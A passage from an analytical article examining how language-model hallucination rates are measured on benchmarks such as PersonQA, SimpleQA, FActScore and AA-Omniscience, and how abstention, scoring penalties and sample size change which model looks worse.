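GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are non-reasoning models, and the other five are reasoning models. "GPT-5" is the developers' name for gpt-5-thinking. The chart in OpenAI's system card gives similar values, with FActScore error rates of 24.2% for o3, 37.7% for o4-mini, and at most 7.8% for every other model. GPT-4o's rate appears to be 5.6%.

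These are rates per claim, so the formula for the chance of at least one error doesn't apply. If o3 had made twice as many claims as GPT-4.1, and they were just as reliable, its rate would still have been 6.7%. Extra claims could have raised it to 23.5% only if they were much less reliable. For example, if o3 had made 100 claims as reliable as GPT-4.1's and added others that were wrong half the time, it would have needed 63 of the less reliable claims to reach that rate.

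Even in GPT-4o's 500-word biographies, Zhao and colleagues found only 9.5% of the facts wrong, far below o3's rate. They used a different checker from OpenAI's, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but greater length alone seems very unlikely to raise the error rate of a model like GPT-4o to o3's.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the lowest FActScore error rate in the table, so high rates are not common to all reasoning models. Small size does not explain o4-mini's result either. On biographies, GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, was wrong less than a third as often as o4-mini, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, was wrong less than a fifth as often.

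Browsing removed most of the errors in biographies. OpenAI reports FActScore error rates of 5.7% for o3 and 5.1% for o4-mini with browsing enabled. On LongFact-Concepts, browsing made much less difference, lowering o3's error rate from 5.9% to 4.5%. The errors in biographies therefore seem to come largely from o3 and o4-mini stating details about people that they could not recall. This also helps explain why o3 could match GPT-4o in ChatGPT conversations but do so much worse on biographies.

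### Abstentions and short answers

A high error rate per claim still doesn't prove that o3 has less factual knowledge. A model can keep its rate low by declining to write about people it has little information on, and FActScore's original rules leave those responses out of the average. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model that abstains often or writes fewer facts may score higher. They recommended publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score, but OpenAI's long-form results include neither.

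OpenAI's checker also ignores statements such as "no reliable information is available" when the model has no web access. It is fair not to penalize admissions of ignorance, but a refusal then leaves almost nothing to grade. OpenAI does not say whether an answer without claims is excluded from the average or counted as error-free.

Differences in how often models decline to answer could produce a large gap in error rates. In an invented example, two models with identical knowledge are asked for biographies of 100 people. Both would get 5% of their claims wrong for the 60 well-known people and 50% wrong for the 40 obscure ones. One model writes all 100 biographies and has an average error rate of 23%. The other declines the 40 obscure people, and its rate is 5%, or 3% if refusals count as free of errors. The gap of 18 to 20 percentage points is about as large as the one between o3 and GPT-4o,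 even though the two invented models have the same knowledge and make the same number of claims per biography.

GPT-5 nano's results suggest that something like this happens in practice. On SimpleQA without web access, it got 11% of the questions right and 31% wrong, so it declined more than half. o3 got 54% right. On biographies, however, GPT-5 nano's claims were wrong about a third as often as o3's. Since GPT-5 nano recalls much less than o3, its lower error rate more likely came from declining some of the requests or keeping to safe statements than from knowing more.

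Short answers raise precision in the same way. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) observe that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake. When they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples selected for precision, its precision rose by 10.9 points, but its answers contained a quarter fewer correct facts. Padding an answer with loosely related facts can also raise precision. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, mentioned that it had few details and then listed correct facts about immigration law. This nearly useless answer received a high score.

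### Comparisons with published claim counts

Chen and colleagues published claim counts, which OpenAI's results lack. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, against their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, on six sets of long-form questions. Their checker, VeriScore, searches Google for evidence supporting each claim. It counts unsupported claims as errors even if nobody has shown them to be false, so the error rates are much higher than OpenAI's.

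The table shows averages over the six tests. The last column is approximate, and comes from dividing supported claims by precision on each test.

| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | All claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | 42 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3 | 27.3 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7 | 27.0 | 59 |

QwQ's results fit the idea that a reasoning model makes more claims, both right and wrong. Per answer, it made about 5 more supported claims than Qwen and 23 more unsupported ones, which raised the unsupported total from about 20 to 43. Using the same averaged split as for PersonQA attempts, about 15 of the 23 extra unsupported claims come from making more claims and 8 from lower precision.

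QwQ's added claims were supported much more often on LongFact than on biographies. Assuming QwQ otherwise repeated Qwen's claims, about 30% of its additional claims on LongFact's broader questions had support. On biographies, it made about 30 more claims per answer than Qwen but gained less than one supported claim.

Making more claims explains much less of the increase for DeepSeek. R1 made slightly more claims than V3 but fewer supported ones, which could not happen if it had kept V3's claims and only added new ones. Only about 2 of R1's 8 additional unsupported claims per answer come from making more claims. On biographies, the two models made about 60 claims each, and the number with support fell from 24 to 19. R1 must have replaced some supported claims with unsupported ones or left them out, but it is unclear from the totals whether it had lost the facts or just wrote about different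 things.

Chen and colleagues also showed that a model can make more claims and fewer errors at once. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason, rewarding it for precision and for answers that a language model judged better than the original model's. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. Adding a strong reward for detail raised the total to 61 claims per answer, a third more than the original model made, and only 17 lacked support. However, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred these more detailed answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time.

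## How the choice of score changes which model looks worse

Counting unsupported claims and asking GPT-4o to pick the better answer lead to different conclusions about whether Chen and colleagues' most detailed model improved on the original. The choice of score also matters on short-answer tests. On each PersonQA question, a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains, and researchers combine the three counts in at least six ways. o3 does better than o1 on two of these scores and worse on the other four.

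### Six scores from the same answers

As before, *N* is the number of questions, *C* the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones. The model abstains on the remaining N − C − W.

- Accuracy is C/N. How often does someone who asks a question get the right answer?
- The overall error rate is W/N. How often do they get a wrong one?
- The error rate among attempted is W/(C + W). If the model gives an answer, how likely is it to be wrong?
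- The error share of non-correct responses is W/(N − C). When the model does not give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of abstaining?
- Right minus wrong is (C − W)/N. By how much do right answers outnumber wrong ones?
- The F-score is 2C/(N + C + W). How well does the model combine getting many questions right with being right when it answers?

Wei and colleagues summarized SimpleQA results with the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, C/(C + W). A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering only a few easy questions.

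The table applies all six to the PersonQA figures that Willison quoted from OpenAI's card, again assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| Score | o1 | o3 | o4-mini | Better of o1 and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% | o3 |
| Overall error rate | 16% | 33% | 48% | o1 |
| Error rate among attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% | o1 |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 30% | 80% | 75% | o1 |
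| Right minus wrong (points) | +31 | +26 | −12 | o1 |
| F-score | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.39 | o3 |

o3's hallucination rate was 1.4, 2.1 or 2.7 times o1's, depending on which of the three error rates is used as the hallucination rate. Its F-score was no worse than o1's.

Compared with o3, o4-mini got fewer questions right and more wrong, so it is hard to see why a user should prefer its answers. But errors make up a slightly smaller share of its non-correct responses, because it abstained on 16 of the 64 questions it did not get right, while o3 abstained on 8 of 41.

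The scores disagree because an extra answer affects each one differently. Suppose o1 answers one more question that it would normally decline, and has a probability *p* of being right. On average, accuracy goes up if *p* is above zero, right minus wrong goes up if *p* is above 50%, and the error rate among attempted questions goes down only if *p* is above 75%, the share of its existing answers that o1 got right. No extra answer can improve the overall error rate or the error share of non-correct responses.

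The new answer, which is correct with probability *p*, adds an average of 2*p* to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so the expected score rises whenever *p* exceeds half the current score. That threshold is 29% for o1. It is never above 50%, because the F-score cannot exceed 1, and it is lowest for the models with the lowest F-scores.

On balance, o3's extra answers were right 41% of the time, which clears the bars for accuracy and the F-score but not the others.

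### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Of all the scores, accuracy sets the lowest bar for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that this is a large part of why hallucinations persist. The paper develops an argument from *Why language models hallucinate*, a preprint that OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech posted in September 2025.

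Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They want to show that a model will produce falsehoods after this stage even if the text contains none. To do so, they turn the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of true statements and plausible errors, and label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that seldom generated errors would have to give them low probabilities, so it would also be good at this sorting task. But some facts have no pattern to learn. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so no classifier can sort those statements well, and a model that can't sort them will sometimes generate the wrong ones. Roughly,

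error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying

The full theorem subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is small when there are many more possible errors than valid answers, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each person. The other is small when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining encourages.

For arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's idea of using the number of items seen once to estimate how many were never seen. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because these appear often in the training text.

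Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and later stages of training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues think that scoring discourages this. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining always scores zero, while the best guess has some chance of being right. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score, however unsure the model is.

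"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and finds only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. That benchmark, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

A developer who chooses training methods by such scores will tend to get a model that guesses. This could explain a shift like the one from o1 to o3, but not its timing. Most of these benchmarks already existed when OpenAI released o1, which declined to answer about a quarter of the PersonQA questions at launch, and all of them existed when it released GPT-5 mini, which declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions. The scores presumably do push developers toward models that guess, but developers can evidently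 resist that pressure.

### The penalty at which o1 and o3 tie

Exams have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Give a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. If it answers with a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that value *t*. Turning the relation around gives the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence:

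L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. An exam can create the same incentive, with only the scale of the marks changed, by giving nothing for a wrong answer and a fraction *t* of a point for abstaining, where *t* is the threshold.

Per hundred PersonQA questions, o1 scores 47 − 16L and o3 scores 59 − 33L. The scores are equal when 17L = 12, or L ≈ 0.71, which corresponds to a threshold of about 41%. o3 is the better model if a wrong answer does less than 0.71 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and o1 is better if it does more.

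The threshold must equal the share of o3's extra answers that were right. Replacing o1 with o3 means accepting 29 more answers, of which 12 are right, so this is worthwhile only for someone who would accept an answer with a 41% chance of being right.

OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. It falls to 0.31 if we use o1's results at launch (55% right, 20% wrong), and is about 0.60 if OpenAI's hallucination rates are shares of attempted questions after all. All of these values are below 1, so o1 scores higher on right minus wrong whichever figures we use. No penalty makes o4-mini better than either of the other models.

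A model that never answered would score zero at any penalty, so zero is a useful minimum for the other models. o1 falls below zero when the penalty exceeds 2.9, and o3 when it exceeds 1.8. At a penalty of 3, o1 scores −1 and o3 scores −40. Someone who needs to be more than 75% sure of a fact would do better not to rely on either model's unchecked answers.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

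If a model isn't told about a penalty, the penalty can only affect how good the model looks afterwards. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question. The model might be told that a wrong answer loses one point, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% sure, or that only right answers count, so it should make its best guess. A good model should be able to follow either instruction.

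To test whether the scoring rule changes what developers would want to adopt, the researchers scored a simple method for reducing hallucinations under different rules. The model answers a question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and gives the first one if they do. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four reasoning models at their default settings. Each pair of numbers in the table shows points per hundred questions without and with the check.

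| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Right minus wrong, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Accuracy minus the right-minus-wrong score gives the number of wrong answers. With no rule stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 per hundred to 14, but also cut its right answers by 7. Grok 4's wrong answers fell from 47 to 15 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28 to 9. By accuracy, all three models got worse, which is Kalai and colleagues' complaint.

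Their claim that open rubrics fix the problem needs some qualification. When the prompt told the models to guess, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points in that column shows the benefit of a second attempt rather than caution. The check already improved scores under right minus wrong when the models had not been told that errors would be penalized, so most of its advantage seems to come from the penalty itself.

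Stating the rule does change the models' own behavior. Without the check, GPT-5's right-minus-wrong score rose from 5 to 18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cautious of the four, got 9 more questions per hundred right when told to guess. All four can move their answering thresholds on request, but not far enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

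Kalai and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini and o4-mini in this way. Their results, given as percentages of all SimpleQA questions, are evidence about whether a difference in hallucination rates comes from knowledge or from the threshold.

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
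| Told to make a best guess | GPT-5 mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| Told to make a best guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini's overall error rate on SimpleQA was 56 percentage points higher than GPT-5 mini's. Adding one instruction reduced the gap to less than 3 points, and GPT-5 mini then answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini. Only about 9% of the extra answers GPT-5 mini gave with the instruction were right. Nearly all of the difference in the two models' error rates therefore comes from how readily they answer.

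Nobody has published the same test for o1 and o3. They differ from the pair in this experiment because o3's accuracy on PersonQA was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, far more than low-quality guesses would add. But the experiment shows that different answering thresholds can produce a very large gap in hallucination rates between models with nearly the same knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with open rubrics are less like ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, whose newer model looks better under the scoring rule they prefer, but they have released their code so anyone can rerun the comparison.

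### A benchmark with a penalty built in

Since November 2025, many of the hallucination rates in the press have come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) described its original design in *AA-Omniscience*. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search or other tools.

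The prompt tells the model to say clearly if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context, and adds that this is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct answer is accurate but lacks detail, such as "25" where the right answer is 24.8.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other scores, here in the same notation as before:

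index = 100 × (C − W)/N

hallucination rate = W/(N − C)

The index is the percentage of responses that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that are not fully correct. Partially correct answers count as neither right nor wrong, but they are included in the denominators of both scores.

At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Those rates cover only the 61% of questions that each model did not get right, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but about 31% wrong, which gave it the highest index, 4.8.

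Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version might deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. The same answers from GPT-5 would then have scored about +14 instead of about −10, well ahead of a model that never answers.

By Kalai and colleagues' standard, the test only partly discloses its scoring rule. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. A model that answers whenever it is at least 40% sure is following the instruction reasonably, yet it loses points on average for answers given with 40% to 50% confidence.

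### GPT-5.5 and the 86% hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Press reports repeated both GPT-5.5 numbers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) concluded that the model looked more like a step backward than forward in declining to answer when it should, though it also reported modest gains on hallucination over GPT-5.4. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) called the rate shockingly high but warned that it did not mean GPT-5.5 hallucinates in most of its answers.

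GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions. It failed to give the right answer to 43%, and in 86% of those cases it gave a wrong one. Subtracting the 37% it got wrong from the 57% it got right gives 20, which matches the index that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed for it that month.

For the other two models, the hallucination rate and the index are enough to recover the rest. With accuracy *c*, hallucination rate *h* and an index *i* written as a fraction, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − c), so

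i = c − h(1 − c)

c = (i + h)/(1 + h)

Claude Opus 4.7 had an index of 26, so its accuracy was 0.62/1.36, or about 46%, and it answered about 20% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an index of 33, so its accuracy was 0.83/1.50, or about 55%, and it answered about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis had listed Gemini's accuracy as 55% in March, which supports the method. The table rounds to whole percentages, and the error rate among attempted questions leaves out partially correct answers.

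| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Error rate among attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 36 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 29 | 50 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 was wrong nearly twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7. That is a serious difference, but probably smaller than a reader would expect from their hallucination rates of 86% and 36%. Gemini's hallucination rate was 14 points higher than Claude's, but it was wrong on only about 3 more questions per hundred and right on about 10 more. When they gave an answer, Gemini and Claude were about equally likely to be wrong.

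### When knowing more raises the rate

One objection to this hallucination rate is that it penalizes models for correct answers. A hypothetical model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure is a wrong answer. Another model that gets 1 right, gets 49 wrong and abstains on 50 has a rate of about 49%, because 49 of its 99 failures are wrong answers.

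Real models come close to this. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. The model was therefore wrong on about 24% of the questions, or about 73% of those it did not get right. On the same version of the test at launch, the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions.

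| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 |

Haiku and Fable 5.1 were each wrong on just under a quarter of the questions, but Fable got four times as many right. Haiku's hallucination rate is about a third of Fable's, yet the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be well over ten times the credit for a right one before Haiku became the better choice. In the same September results, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question.

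The error share of non-correct responses can also rise when a model learns more, even if it makes no additional errors. On PersonQA, o1 abstained on 37 of every 100 questions. If it learned the answers to 10 of those, it would still get 16 wrong, but its non-correct responses would fall from 53 to 43, so the error share would rise from 30% to 37%. New knowledge lowers this rate only when it replaces wrong answers.

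Jackson and colleagues present the hallucination rate as the likelihood that a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so it was never meant to measure how often the model is wrong overall. The overall error rate also depends on how much the model knows. A model that knows nearly everything will have a low error rate even if it guesses recklessly whenever it doesn't know. On this defense of the rate, GPT-5.5's 86% correctly describes a model that rarely admits ignorance, despite its high accuracy. This is useful to know for anyone asking harder questions, which the model is less likely to know the answers to.

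The score is meant to measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and for o1 and o3 it does capture a real difference. On questions they didn't answer correctly, o1 usually abstained and o3 usually gave a wrong answer. But the score is only an approximation. It treats a lucky guess as knowledge and drops it from the denominator, and it counts a mistaken belief as a failure to abstain, even though the model may hold that belief with high confidence. The remaining questions also differ between models. Most of the questions Fable 5.1 failed were too hard for Haiku as well, but Haiku also failed many easier ones, and it may be easier for a model to recognize that it doesn't know the answer to one kind of question than the other. Comparing the two models on the questions both failed would be fairer, but the published totals do not allow it.

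A model can also know a lot without having a high hallucination rate. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the formula above, it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong and its hallucination rate is about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Carbon's result would be strong on any of the six scores.

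The hallucination rate causes more trouble when it is part of a larger average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on the new test and a 5% weight to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Suppose Fable 5.1 replaced abstentions with right answers on 1% of the questions. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score, but its hallucination rate would rise by about 2.2 points, from 69% to 71%, and that would subtract 0.11. Given the rounding in the published figures, these effects roughly cancel, so a developer in this position would gain almost nothing on the index by having the model answer correctly where it now abstains.

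### The cost of an error

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, reports a calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from its success rate. This score doesn't weigh right answers against wrong ones, but Kalai and colleagues explain that it can't stand in for a hallucination rate, because a model that answered every question wrongly would have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time. The error would be the highest possible for a model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence.

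Any score that ranks models by their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions has to weigh these against each other. Accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers any more than abstentions. In right minus wrong, each wrong answer cancels one right answer. The overall error rate gives no credit for right answers, so a model that always abstains gets a perfect result. With the F-score, the penalty depends on how well the model is already doing. At o1's level, a wrong answer cancels about 0.4 of a right one, and the penalty is larger for better models. Each weighting is defensible for some purpose, but a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which one it uses.

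According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking rules out plain accuracy as a measure of usefulness but fits any penalty above zero for wrong answers. A penalty of 0.1 would make o3 clearly better than o1, while a penalty of 2 would make it clearly worse. Kalai and colleagues do not think a single penalty could be right for every use. For example, inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry.

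The ranking of the three models from spring 2026 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 scores best if the penalty is less than about a tenth of the credit for a right answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores best from there up to about 2.5 times that credit. Claude Opus 4.7 overtakes Gemini somewhere between 3 and 5 times, but by then all three have negative scores, and a user would do better without any of them. Claude's low hallucination rate therefore never makes it the best choice in this comparison, at least with the threshold for answering that it used on this test. It might have abstained more and scored better if it had been told that errors were penalized that heavily, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did.

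For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the break-even penalty is about 0.65, close to the 0.71 for o3 and o1. In both pairs, the extra answers from the model that answered more often were right about two times in five. That may be good enough for someone who wants a name to look up and can check it in a minute, but someone who will copy the answer into a patient's file would be much better off with no answer.

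## Small, private and changing benchmarks

All of these scores are calculated from counts of right and wrong answers, which depend on the questions a developer asks and the answers it accepts. If PersonQA were small enough, luck with the questions could produce a jump from 16% to 33%, and using a different score would not make the comparison reliable.

### What is public about PersonQA

OpenAI built PersonQA and has not released the questions. In the o1 system card, OpenAI lists it among tests that "aim to elicit hallucinations", so its results don't estimate how often models hallucinate on ordinary questions. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the test contains 18 categories of facts about people. One of its questions apparently concerns a well-known person's children.

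OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the hallucination rate more precisely than the o3 card does, as measuring whether the model "answer[ed] the question incorrectly". This wording supports treating the published rates as shares of all questions.

OpenAI published PersonQA results in six system cards between December 2024 and July 2025 without stating in any of them how many questions the test has. It does give numbers for some other tests, such as the roughly 200 prompts listed in the deep research card for each text-only test of resistance to malicious instructions. In the o3 card, OpenAI warned that one of o4-mini's low scores came from a category with only 30 prompts. People outside the company can't tell whether PersonQA is small, but they can calculate how small it would have to be for chance to explain the rise in hallucinations.

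### How many questions chance would allow

Treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, and suppose for now that each model answers its own separate draw of *n* questions. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to luck, is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For rates of 16% and 33%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3555/n), where n is the number of questions each model answers. A gap is conventionally significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which a 17-point gap does at about 48 questions. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 6 points and the gap nearly three times as large. Using o1's launch figure of 20% instead of 16% raises the minimum to about 87 questions.

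OpenAI presumably gave both models the same questions, which changes the calculation. A question that both models get wrong, or that neither gets wrong, contributes nothing to the gap. Only the disagreements matter. Let *b* be the share of questions that only o3 gets wrong and *c* the share that only o1 gets wrong. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If the models' errors are unrelated, this gives the same 48 questions as before. If o3 repeats all of o1's errors and adds its own, *c* is zero and o3 is wrong in every disagreement. Six disagreements in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), and a test of about 35 questions would produce six. If the models never miss the same question, the test would need a little over 60 questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the true minimum is probably below 48.

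### A clue in the decimals

OpenAI has, perhaps without meaning to, published some evidence about PersonQA's size. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI gave results to one decimal place:

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| o1-mini | 19.6% | 27.4% |
| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's share of right answers is 1.0 point above o1-mini's share of wrong ones, or between 0.9 and 1.1 points allowing for rounding. If both shares come from whole numbers of questions out of the same total, they differ by at least one question. Each question is then worth at most 1.1 points, so the test has at least 91 questions.

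No total up to 500 questions can produce all six percentages. A test with 500 questions, for example, cannot produce o3-mini's 21.7%, because 108 right answers would be 21.6% and 109 would be 21.8%.

This inference assumes that OpenAI asked each question once, gave no partial credit and divided every figure by the same total. If it averaged several runs, a smaller set of questions could produce the same decimals. But if the test has 500 questions or more, the standard error of the gap between o1 and o3 is at most 2.7 points, and the gap is more than six times that.

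PersonQA might also ask several questions about each person. A model that knows little about someone will tend to miss most of the questions about them, so these questions carry less information than the same number about different people. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. With 18 questions per person and a fairly high correlation of 0.3, 500 questions would carry as much information as about 82 independent ones, still well above 48. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, chance is a poor explanation for o3's rise.

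With 500 questions, the 3-point difference between the hallucination rates of o3 (33%) and GPT-4o (30%) would be about one standard error, so PersonQA may be too small to distinguish the two models.

OpenAI does not publish confidence intervals for PersonQA. For its tests of dangerous capabilities, it usually treats the questions as fixed and resamples only the model's attempts at them. This captures how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but not how much its score would change with different questions. OpenAI acknowledges in the o3-mini card that this method can understate uncertainty for very small question sets.

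### Large tests of one kind of fact

SimpleQA is large enough that its sampling error is small. With 4,326 questions and error rates of 44% for o1 and 51% for o3, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the 7-point gap is more than six standard errors. A gap of that size would be significant with about 390 questions.

A low sampling error means that other questions of the same kind would give a similar result, but it does not make the test representative of hallucination in general. Adding more questions of the same kind would not change that. On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate is 3 points higher than GPT-4o's. On SimpleQA, it is 6 points lower (46% against 52%) in OpenAI's tests of both models for the GPT-5 system card. Whether the reasoning model appears to hallucinate more than the ordinary one therefore depends on the test. OpenAI also cautions that neither test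 covers fields such as chemistry.

Both tests also measure recall without web search. Three months after the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3's hallucination rate with browsing enabled was 2.4% on PersonQA and 4.6% on SimpleQA. The original 33% therefore reflects o3 relying on memory, and is a poor guide to what ChatGPT users see when the model looks things up.

### Scores that move under the same name

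OpenAI's system cards often repeat older models' results for comparison, and the numbers sometimes differ from card to card. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Test | Model | Earlier card | Right / wrong | Later card | Right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | December 2024 | 55 / 20 | April 2025 | 47 / 16 |
| PersonQA | GPT-4o | December 2024 | 50 / 30 | February 2025 | 28 / 52 |
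| SimpleQA | o1 | December 2024 | 47 / 44 | April 2025 | 47 / 44 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | December 2024 | 38 / 61 | August 2025 | 44 / 52 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | April 2025 | 49 / 51 | August 2025 | 54 / 46 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 / 79 | August 2025 | 24 / 75 |

The largest change is probably a clerical error. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) lists GPT-4o with a PersonQA accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52%, which were GPT-4o-mini's results in December. The mix-up probably began in the o3-mini card a month earlier, where the text refers to GPT-4o but the table gives the same numbers under GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who took GPT-4o's score from the GPT-4.5 card would have concluded that o3, at 33%, hallucinated far less than GPT-4o.

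The change in o3's SimpleQA score is harder to dismiss. Its hallucination rate fell from 51% to 46% in four months, almost as large a change as the 7-point rise from o1 to o3. On a test of this size, 5 points is between four and five standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions does not explain the drop. A change in how willing o3 was to answer does not explain it either, because o3 answered essentially every question both times, and about 5 answers in every hundred went from wrong to right.

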